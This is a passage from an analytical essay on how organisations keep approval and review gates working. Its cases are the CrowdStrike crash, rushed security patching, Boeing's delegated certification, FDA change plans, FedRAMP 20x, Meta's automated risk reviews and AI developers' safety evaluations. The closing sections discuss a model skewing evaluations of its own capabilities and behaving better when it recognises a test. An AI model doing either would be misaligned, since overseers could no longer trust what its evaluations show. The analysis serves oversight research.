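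Speed is a serious argument for an exemption, since customers under attack can't wait weeks for protection. But this update was meant to gather data about possible new attack techniques, so a delay of a few hours would probably have done little harm. CrowdStrike had exempted a whole class of updates for a reason that applied to only some of them. It had also defined the class by what the updates consisted of, although a data file that can crash a computer needs as much care as code that can. CrowdStrike put each new Windows version of Falcon through Microsoft's certification programme, but those tests could cover only the content files available at the time.

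### Emergency procedures that become routine

Unlike CrowdStrike's exemption, which was permanent, an emergency procedure is supposed to be temporary. It lets staff shorten the usual tests and approvals for an urgent fix, but if urgent fixes keep arriving, staff may never return to the full process.

AI finds security flaws quickly, both for attackers and for the organisations that must repair them, and this has made urgent fixes more common. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on repairing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told her that security teams "don't always have time to fully test every update". Amit Shah, another executive she interviewed, pointed out that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation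 but not the systems the patch will affect.

The issue drew public attention in November 2026, when several large organisations had outages within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collects the available explanations for each.

| Date | Organisation | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A failure during a server upgrade, linked to a hidden defect in a network fix whose rollout began in the summer |
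| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network, which grounded flights nationwide for over four hours |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | "Scheduled routine maintenance", according to the agency; security patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

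No evidence links these outages to one another or to AI-written code. The government and the companies found no sign of a cyberattack, and Microsoft ruled out AI and agents as the cause of its outage.

There is better evidence that hurried patching contributed to some of the outages, and it is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed real-time security patching for the recent banking problems, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026). *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a similar account from an unnamed congressional official, who said that organisations were pushing through more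 patches at once than their systems could handle. Tangermann's headline overstates AI's role, because if AI finds a real flaw and a bank then installs a faulty patch, the error is in the patch or its testing.

Any link between the other outages and urgent security work is speculative. Microsoft did not disclose the purpose of its summer network fix, and the reported causes of the Apple and aviation agency outages do not include security patches. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, questions whether outages have become more frequent, and blames decades of underinvestment in old systems.

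The NSA's two explanations may both be true. Staff can install an urgent patch during scheduled maintenance, and if they do so every week, the emergency procedure has become routine.

Skipping tests can still be the right choice. Suppose the payments service needs two days to test a patch properly, and testing lowers the chance of an outage from 2% to 0.5%. If an outage costs $1 million, testing saves an average of $15,000. Suppose also that each day of delay carries a 0.1% chance of a break-in costing $10 million. Waiting two days then costs an average of $20,000, so the company should install the patch at once. If the flaw is instead in an internal system that attackers are a tenth as likely to reach, waiting costs only $2,000 and the company should test first. A rule that treats every security patch as an emergency would wrongly skip testing in the second case.

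The FCA found that emergency changes at financial firms caused slightly fewer incidents than other changes, but the changes it studied date from 2019, before AI began finding flaws in large numbers. The finding may not hold now, because staff can't give hundreds of urgent changes the special care they can give one.

Steinhauer expects the rush to pass once organisations have repaired the underlying flaws. He compares it to closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but better than letting the bridge collapse. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary procedure, but to know whether the procedure is still temporary, a company would have to track what share of its changes use the emergency route and whether anyone completes the postponed tests.

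### Edits to the gate itself

An approval step can also fail because someone has changed its settings. Suppose the payments service requires the head of payments risk to approve any new refund limit above $100. During the Christmas rush, a manager raises that threshold to $500 so that the head of risk can concentrate on the largest cases, and nobody lowers it in January. A new refund limit of $200 then takes effect without her seeing it. She is still the official approver, and her record shows no mistakes.

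An edit like this can do more damage than a bad change to the product, because it can let through every later change that the gate would have caught. Yet it often looks like minor administration, and the people who maintain the pipeline may be able to make it without asking anyone. The damage can also stay hidden, as when the default setting left some of libcrux's proofs unchecked.

Sometimes a supplier changes the approval step. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, a classifier took over the permission check in new sessions, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. This probably made the check stronger for most users, but a small company whose policy promised customers that a developer approved every command could have broken that promise without changing anything itself. Anthropic initially left auto mode optional for enterprise customers, to give their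 administrators time to review the change.

### Does "normalisation of deviance" explain these failures?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the best-known theory of how organisations come to accept danger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in cold weather and let hot gas escape through a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had known for years that the seals on returning boosters were sometimes damaged, which the design did not allow for. Each time, they analysed the damage, concluded that there was still a safety margin, and approved further flights, until they came to expect damage they had once treated as a warning.

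Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The people involved were mostly following the rules, and NASA's formal reviews approved each step. In her theory, people notice a warning sign, find a reason to accept it, treat the lack of a disaster as confirmation that they were right, and then judge the next warning by the looser standard. A skipped or missing check does not by itself count as normalisation of deviance.

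CrowdStrike's failure fits only part of this sequence, and inadequate testing explains the crash better. The company took earlier successes as evidence that the next update was safe, but those updates had worked perfectly and left no damage to explain away. None of them had used the 21st value, so their success was no evidence that using it was safe. CrowdStrike's official procedure did not include a staged release, so staff had not drifted away from a stricter one.

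The AWS incident is harder to classify because the two accounts differ. Vaughan's theory would fit well if engineers had grown used to letting agents work on live systems without a second approval, and had kept doing so after earlier incidents. The employee's description of the outages as foreseeable supports this reading. Pressure to use the tools may have contributed, since Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use. If, as Amazon maintains, the engineer had wider permissions than anyone realised, nobody had accepted a warning sign, and the cause was an unnoticed mistake.

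Allow-rules resemble the later part of Vaughan's sequence. A user grants an exception, nothing goes wrong, and a broader exception seems safe. But Anthropic's figures are totals for all users, so they don't show whether individuals loosened their rules gradually or wrote a broad one on the first day. They also don't show whether anyone ignored a near miss.

The rush to patch could become a clear example of what Vaughan describes. Security teams know that they are releasing updates without full testing, and the November outages were a visible warning. If organisations treat such outages as a normal part of staying secure, without checking whether the risk of attack still justifies skipping full tests, they will repeat what NASA did with the damaged seals. So far, Steinhauer's position is a deliberate trade-off between two dangers, and under Vaughan's theory such a trade-off is not always a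 mistake.

### When people have good reason to bypass a gate

Many approval steps seem worth bypassing to the people who have to go through them. If reviewers approve most dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, a developer who switches the step off loses little protection and saves a good deal of time. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. On this view, whoever designed the approval step is at fault, and disciplining the engineers would not fix the cause.

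This is a strong argument against badly designed gates, but a weaker one for letting each person decide when to bypass them. The developer saves time, but the customers whose records are in the database bear much of the risk, so a bypass can make sense for her and still be bad for the company. She also knows only her own work. In the Amazon outage of 5 March, whoever released the change without formal approval may have had a sensible reason, but could not have expected to lose millions of orders.

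Private bypasses also make a bad approval step harder to fix. If half the developers have exempted their agents, the step causes few delays or complaints, and managers may conclude that it works well. An open request to remove it would force them to look at what it catches and how much it delays work.

Gusto dealt with the problem openly by replacing the gate for everyone. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included at least one blocked action, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is useful. The figure doesn't distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones, so some blocks may have stopped harmless work and given engineers a new reason to look for a way round. Amazon's reset carried a similar risk, because requiring two reviewers gives busy engineers more to avoid. Limiting the reset to 90 days and the most critical systems probably made it easier to accept, provided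 the software enforced the second review.

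## What happens when a certifier delegates or automates its approvals?

An outside certifier is supposed to catch problems that a company's own reviews miss. Some companies have automated those reviews because they have too few reviewers. Certifiers have the same shortage, and they have responded by delegating their authority to company staff, approving changes in advance, or accepting evidence generated by software.

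The table compares four arrangements. Boeing employees certified much of the 737 MAX airliner on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get planned changes approved together. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services, now accepts automated checks in place of much written evidence. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has automated much of its own review of product risks.

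| | Who supplies the evidence? | Who judges it? | Who can stop release? | Who checks the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing's engineers | Boeing employees acting for the FAA, and FAA staff for the work the agency kept | The FAA | An FAA oversight office |
| FDA change plans | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, using tests the FDA has accepted | The manufacturer before an update, the FDA afterwards | FDA inspectors |
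| FedRAMP 20x | The cloud provider's automated checks | An independent assessor, then FedRAMP | FedRAMP, or an agency that declines to use the service | FedRAMP, which approves the assessors |
| Meta's risk review | The product team and automated scans | A program in routine cases, experts in others | Experts in the cases they review, otherwise the product team | Meta's auditors, a board committee and an outside assessor |

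### How Boeing's staff certified the 737 MAX

The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for decades because it has too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Under its current programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a unit of Boeing employees can confirm on the agency's behalf that a design meets the rules. FAA (2026) describes this unit as an independent group within the company, but Boeing pays its members. At the time of the crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them.

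The case centred on software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward, so the nose tended to rise in some steep, high-speed manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The first version acted only when one sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at a steep angle and another showed high acceleration. It could tilt the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time.

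In 2016, test flights revealed a similar handling problem at low speed. This problem occurred without high acceleration, so Boeing removed the acceleration condition and let MCAS act on a single angle sensor. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. If the pilots corrected the tilt and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again after five seconds, so one broken sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

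Boeing's engineers judged that these changes did not make a false activation more dangerous, and the company did not send the FAA a new full safety assessment. Their analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

### What the inquiries found

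In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that MCAS was never evaluated as a complete function in the certification documents. The FAA knew too little about the system to judge independently whether Boeing's planned certification work was adequate.

In 2020, the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

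The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published the most detailed account in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA inside the company knew about this, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in this role who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

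These findings count against delegation, but the same report also describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Even if the FAA had kept all the work on MCAS, its engineers would still have needed someone to tell them about the 2.5 degrees and managers willing to support them.

### The 2020 law and the return of Boeing's powers

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the crew. The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The agency must also approve each member of a company's ODA unit, and managers who interfere with a member's work face penalties.

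The law addresses the failures in the MCAS case but doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the unit's members still work for the manufacturer. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit to make retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay.

The FAA also took back Boeing's separate power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate and are the last step before delivery. It stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the larger 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a MAX in flight. Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* notes that this led to a production limit of 38 MAX aircraft a month.

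FAA (2025) announced that Boeing would regain part of the power from 29 September that year, with the agency and Boeing issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has again been able to issue them for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. According to the FAA, inspections over eight months found similar results in the weeks when Boeing issued certificates and the weeks when the agency did.

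Alternating the weeks was a sensible test, because both sides inspected similar aircraft from the same factories. But the FAA's announcement gives no figures, and Boeing's inspectors knew the agency was comparing them with its own, so they may be less careful once the comparison ends. The FAA says it will continue to inspect and audit production, and giving up the certificates lets its inspectors spend more time on earlier stages of manufacturing. That is a reasonable use of scarce staff if the earlier stages are where faults arise.

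The return of this power doesn't show that Boeing's staff can be trusted to judge a design. According to Airways, the decision covers individual aircraft, not the approval of the 737 MAX or 787 as a type. The dangerous version of MCAS was part of the approved design, so an aircraft built exactly to the drawings would have passed its final inspection and still had the fault. Inspecting each aircraft verifies that it matches the design, but the MAX needed better validation of the design itself. The FAA never entirely withdrew Boeing's authority to do design work for it, and in 2025 it renewed the company's ODA for three years.

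### What the MAX case teaches about machines

The FAA delegated its work on MCAS to people, not software. The case is therefore not evidence that automated approval is unsafe, even though the system that failed was automated.

An approval covers only the version that the checker examined, whether that checker is a person or a program. The MAX entered service with a 2.5-degree version of MCAS, but the assessment had covered a 0.6-degree version. Software could help prevent this mismatch by blocking release whenever the approved design and the final design differ.

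The findings about pressure apply less well to automated approvals. A manager can't intimidate a program but may be able to loosen its thresholds. Boeing's employees knew about the ten-second simulator test and could have reported it, but an automated check can't flag a test result that nobody has entered.

### Approving a medical device's changes in advance

The MAX changed after its assessment, and AI in medical devices is likely to change often, because manufacturers can retrain it on new data. A company would normally need fresh permission for each significant change. The FDA also accepts a predetermined change control plan, which Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* says lets manufacturers make preapproved modifications without separate authorisation for each. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains that the FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application.

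The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) summarises the three parts of a plan: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely effects, including new risks.

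Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, and the authorised version finds 92% of bleeds. The plan might let the company retrain the software on images from new scanners if the new version finds at least 92% of bleeds in a set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. When an update passes, the company can release it without asking the FDA again. The company can't use the plan to release an update that fails, or to release the software for use on children if the plan covers only adults.

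Such a plan is a standing permission, but it is much narrower than the allow-rules that let a coding agent run any Python script, because it lists the permitted changes and sets a test for each. A similar plan for MCAS might have allowed any tilt up to 0.6 degrees and required a new application for anything larger.

The manufacturer still runs the tests and decides whether a change falls within the plan. FDA inspectors can examine the manufacturer's records later, and the agency can act against a device that harms patients, but by then the update is in use. A company that wrongly decided the plan covered a change could release it without anyone outside the company noticing. Boeing made a similar mistake when it judged that its change to MCAS added no danger.

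The choice of baseline for the tests also matters, because a plan may cover many updates. If each version only had to come within one percentage point of the previous one, five updates could all pass while together reducing the share of bleeds found from 92% to 87%. Comparing each update with the originally authorised version prevents this.

Repeated attempts create a similar problem. Suppose an inadequate update has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tries 20 inadequate updates and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The company could then release an update that passed and truthfully report that it had. A plan could prevent this by requiring the company to record every attempt and retest the successful version on scans the company has never used before.

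Reviewing the plan is therefore harder than reviewing a single update, because a mistake in the plan affects every later version. But the reviewer does this work once, before the company has spent money on a particular update and has a reason to argue for its release. For frequent, similar changes, this is probably a better use of an expert's time than reviewing a separate application for each one.

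### A cloud service that FedRAMP could not refuse

FedRAMP began in 2011 so that federal agencies would not each have to vet the same cloud service. Under its older process, Rev5, a provider describes its security in a document that often exceeds 800 pages (Teuscher, 2025, *Automating the RMF*). An independent assessor audits the service, and an agency authorises it. Assessments are annual, so the document may no longer match the system by the time an official relies on it.

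Careful human review under this process did not always protect agencies. ProPublica investigated the approval of GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. In 2020, FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. By October 2023, they had spent 480 hours and held 18 technical sessions without getting the diagrams. A new team later reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised the product in December 2024, with a warning to agencies about unknown risks.

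FedRAMP's rules had let agencies use GCC High while the review continued. By the time the reviewers reached their conclusion, several agencies depended on GCC High, and the team's summary cited the effect on those agencies as a reason not to refuse approval. Microsoft maintains that it supplied comprehensive documentation, and its representative complained that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted.

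The reviewers noticed that essential evidence was missing, but they could not act on this because the consequences of refusing approval had become too serious. Replacing them with better reviewers, human or automated, would not have solved that problem.

The assessors also had a conflict of interest, because the company they assess hires and pays them. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, two firms privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft. One of them, Kratos, told ProPublica that it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and that Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams.

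### How FedRAMP 20x automates the evidence

FedRAMP 20x, which the government announced in March 2025, replaces much of the written description with Key Security Indicators. These are short statements of what a secure service must achieve, and providers use programs to show that they meet them. Teuscher, an industry participant who led several products' submissions in the first pilot and so isn't a neutral observer, counted 51 requirements under seven headings. FedRAMP aimed to automate checking for at least 80% of them. Some checks remained manual during the pilot.

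One requirement was to limit the traffic entering and leaving every part of the system. A program can check this as often as the provider likes by listing the provider's servers and reading each one's settings. Another requirement was to design the system to minimise its "attack surface", the places where an intruder could try to get in. A program can count the open connections, but an engineer has to decide which ones the service needs.

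FedRAMP's current rules for Class C, the middle of three security levels above the entry class, require a provider to have at least two automated methods of checking each indicator (FedRAMP, 2026). The provider must have verified its evidence within the seven days before it applies, and an independent assessor must have completed an assessment within the previous three months. The provider remains responsible for the accuracy of everything it submits, even if an outside tool produced it.

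Having two methods helps only if they don't make the same mistakes. If both start from the same list of servers, neither will find a server missing from the list. Someone therefore has to review the checks themselves, and in draft guidance FedRAMP directs assessors to examine the systems that validate the indicators as well as the indicators. In its account of the second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) reports that reviews went faster when the assessor had read the code of the automated checks and the provider had clearly defined what would count as a failure. It also reports that assessors were unsure how deeply to test.

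The first pilot showed that even when a program can produce evidence every hour, a person still has to decide whether it is good enough. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that 26 providers sent complete submissions between May and August 2025, but staff had finished reviewing only 13 by the end of September. Unexpectedly high demand caused the backlog, and a government shutdown then delayed the remaining reviews.

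FedRAMP 20x left the pilot stage in summer 2026. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the programme will accept no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to earn a full Class C certification, and that nearly 100 other products had begun the process by early November. The table combines Will's counts with the cost and time estimates FedRAMP gives providers.

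| Class | Intended use | Estimated cost and time | Full certifications | Pilot certifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entry to the federal market | Under $10,000, under 2 months | 7 | not reported |
| B | Small-scale or light use | About $100,000, 3–6 months | 0 | 12 |
| C | Services used across an agency | About $200,000, 6–12 months | 1 | About 14 |
| D | The highest level | Due by August 2027 | 0 | not reported |

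These figures show that providers want the new process, but not whether it makes government data safer. FedRAMP says that the first pilot improved "confidence and overall security", but gives no measurement. It would be useful to compare how many serious weaknesses independent testers find in similar services certified under each process. Frequent checks should at least reveal some problems, such as a disabled firewall, sooner than an annual audit would.

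Clear formats and failure criteria may also prevent some disputes like the one over Microsoft's diagrams, but they won't make it easier to refuse a product that agencies already depend on. In a blog post that Will quotes, FedRAMP says agencies already widely use products with pilot certifications, although it lacks the data to show how widely. If a serious weakness appeared in one of those products, officials could face much the same choice they faced with GCC High.

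It is also unclear who makes the final judgement about security. FedRAMP has roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million. The agency that houses it told ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review. An agency official may see a FedRAMP certificate and assume someone else has decided the service is safe.

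### Meta's "instant decision"

Meta reviews new features for risks to privacy, children and public safety before it releases them. Its agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, requires the privacy reviews. In May 2025, the US broadcaster NPR reported, based on internal company documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*).

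Under the earlier system, a feature could not reach users until risk assessors approved it. Under the new one, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements. A person reviews the project if it involves new risks or if the team asks for a review. Allyn and Bond also found that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

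Meta objected to this account. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said that people write the rules in advance and the system applies them. For example, staff might write standard rules for deleting users' data, and the system would check each new product against them. If the system flags an issue or has no rule for it, the case goes to a person.

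Both descriptions can be true, because they refer to different decisions. People at Meta set the rules, and in routine cases a program determines how they apply to a particular product. The process Sherman describes resembles the FDA's change plans, except that no regulator approves Meta's rules beforehand.

The strongest criticism is that the product team supplies the evidence. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". If a team doesn't realise that its feature will appeal to 12-year-olds, it will answer the question about children wrongly, and even a perfect set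 of rules will give the wrong result. The team also confirms its own compliance, which weakens the separation of duties that the assessors used to provide.

In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argue more broadly that AI can't recognise new risks because it can only repeat patterns from its training. They also argue that a system trained on Meta's past approvals would repeat the company's past mistakes. The first claim is too strong, since AI agents have found software faults that nobody had reported before. The second would be a serious problem if Meta trained its system that way, but Sherman describes rules that people write.

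One of the critics' own examples weakens the case for going back to human review. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, all approved an internal policy that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, even though they understood the social context. The example better supports another of the critics' demands, that Meta publish its assessments so that outsiders can examine them.

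In March 2026, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products described the system in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). Protti says that Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that experts used to spend hours gathering information just to start one. AI now fills in documents, finds the legal requirements that apply, and scans product proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. The scans partly answer Krieger's objection, because the system no longer depends only on what the product team thinks to mention.

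Protti writes that in most cases AI does "a first pass" while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or serious risks. He doesn't say whether an expert checks every case before launch or only a sample afterwards, but he says he wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", which suggests a sample. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* describes an internal memo announcing cuts to Meta's risk staff as automation took over routine compliance work.

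Protti claims that the new system identifies risks earlier and produces "dramatically better outcomes", but he gives no error rates for it or for the human reviews it replaced. Meta told NPR that it audits automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. Meta also says it has an independent board committee that meets at least quarterly and hears about an outside assessment of the privacy programme. These are the right kinds of safeguard, but their value depends on how many individual decisions the auditors examine and how they choose them.

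Suppose Meta automates 27,000 reviews a year, and its auditors check 300 at random and find no mistakes. If 1% of the automated decisions were wrong, the auditors would still have about a 5% chance of finding none of the mistakes, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. So the auditors can't confidently rule out an error rate just under 1%, or up to about 270 wrong decisions a year. Most of those might concern minor features, but one could affect millions of children. Meta could learn more from the same number of audits by checking a larger share of the features that children use.

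## Who should approve an AI model when AI runs its safety tests?

Like Meta's product teams, developers of AI models review their own products, but an AI model can help write and repair its own tests and read the results. The possible harms are also larger, including help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, and sabotage by a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from what its developers intended).

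### From test scores to a signature

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) starts with automated evaluations. Each has a preset threshold score that suggests a model may be dangerously capable. Experts then look more closely, for example by trying to draw out the dangerous behaviour themselves or by running laboratory studies. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reads both, assesses the remaining risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

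Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect in July, in-house experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that chooses some of the directors.

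Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so a model can come out between reports. Each release has its own system card, which describes the model's tests and their results. If the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic must also publish an analysis of the added risk.

At both companies, programs can set the tasks, run them and count the correct answers. People choose what to test and which score should cause alarm. They also decide whether a high score means a real attacker would gain anything, and how much remaining risk is acceptable.

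The scores leave more to judgement than this division suggests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the framework's highest danger level for hacking. OpenAI had come to that view the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. No score can establish such a conclusion, because it is a judgement about what the tests may have missed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that later that month OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework.

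Anthropic has a different problem with its tests of whether AI can automate research. The best of them have saturated, meaning that models score so near the maximum that the tests can't separate a capable model from a far more capable one. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from such automation as low in its 186-page August report, but with less confidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

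Approval then depends more on judgement, which can also rest on thin evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the company's case was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk, because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

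### When a model works on its own tests

Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had used the model extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluation, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence how its own capabilities are measured.

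An honest mistake by the model can do the same damage. Suppose a company gives a model 100 hacking tasks and calls in the experts if it scores at least 50%. The model completes 42. An engineer asks it to look through the failures, and it reports that 5 of the tasks were broken, which makes the score 42 out of 95, or 44%. If 20 were actually broken, the correct score was 42 out of 80, or 52.5%, and the company should have called in the experts. Broken tasks are common enough for this to matter, as OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks showed. In a test of dangerous abilities, a broken task that wrongly fails the model makes it look safer than it is.

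Engineers can check repairs to test code fairly easily by comparing the old and new versions and running both. A model's interpretation of the results is harder to check, because people ask a model to summarise 10,000 records so that they don't have to read them. A second model from another company could repeat the work, though the two would share some errors. People could also decide which tasks are broken before anyone sees the score, which would at least remove the temptation to pick faults that move the score in favour of release.

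As AI does more of the research, it also handles more of the evidence about safety. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites estimates that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by at least 1.5 times, in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and by about 1.7 times, in the card for a Haiku model. Anthropic also plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour, including behaviour by AI systems. Claude writes most of the company's code, so people probably could not read those logs unaided.

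The policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence, and hold their analyses to very high standards. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it unless others do.

### When a model recognises a test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Let p be the share of real situations in which a model misbehaves, and q the share of tests it recognises as tests. If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as usual, it will misbehave in p(1 − q) of tests. If p is 5%, a model that recognises 40% of tests will misbehave in 3% of them, and one that recognises 80% will misbehave in 1%. The second model will look three times as safe, although both misbehave equally often in real use.

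OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026 and quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, records more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. OpenAI also reported that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. The model may have improved, or it may have noticed more often that the workplace was simulated. These two results don't show how much each explanation contributed.

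Measuring q would help, but researchers can count only the signs they can detect, and a model may suspect a test without writing that down. Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. For example, a model may delete customer records because it concludes they are fake, when it would have left real ones alone.

Developers can also examine records of real use, where there is no test to recognise, but by then any harm has already happened.

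### What METR found at Anthropic

Outside reviewers can draw on evidence other than a model's behaviour in tests. The fullest example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which bears on a threshold in Anthropic's policy. The company would meet that threshold if its models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerated progress.

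For the second route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, a doubled year brings a gain of about 81-fold.

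Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

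The public wording was therefore defensible, but it understated how close the company was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

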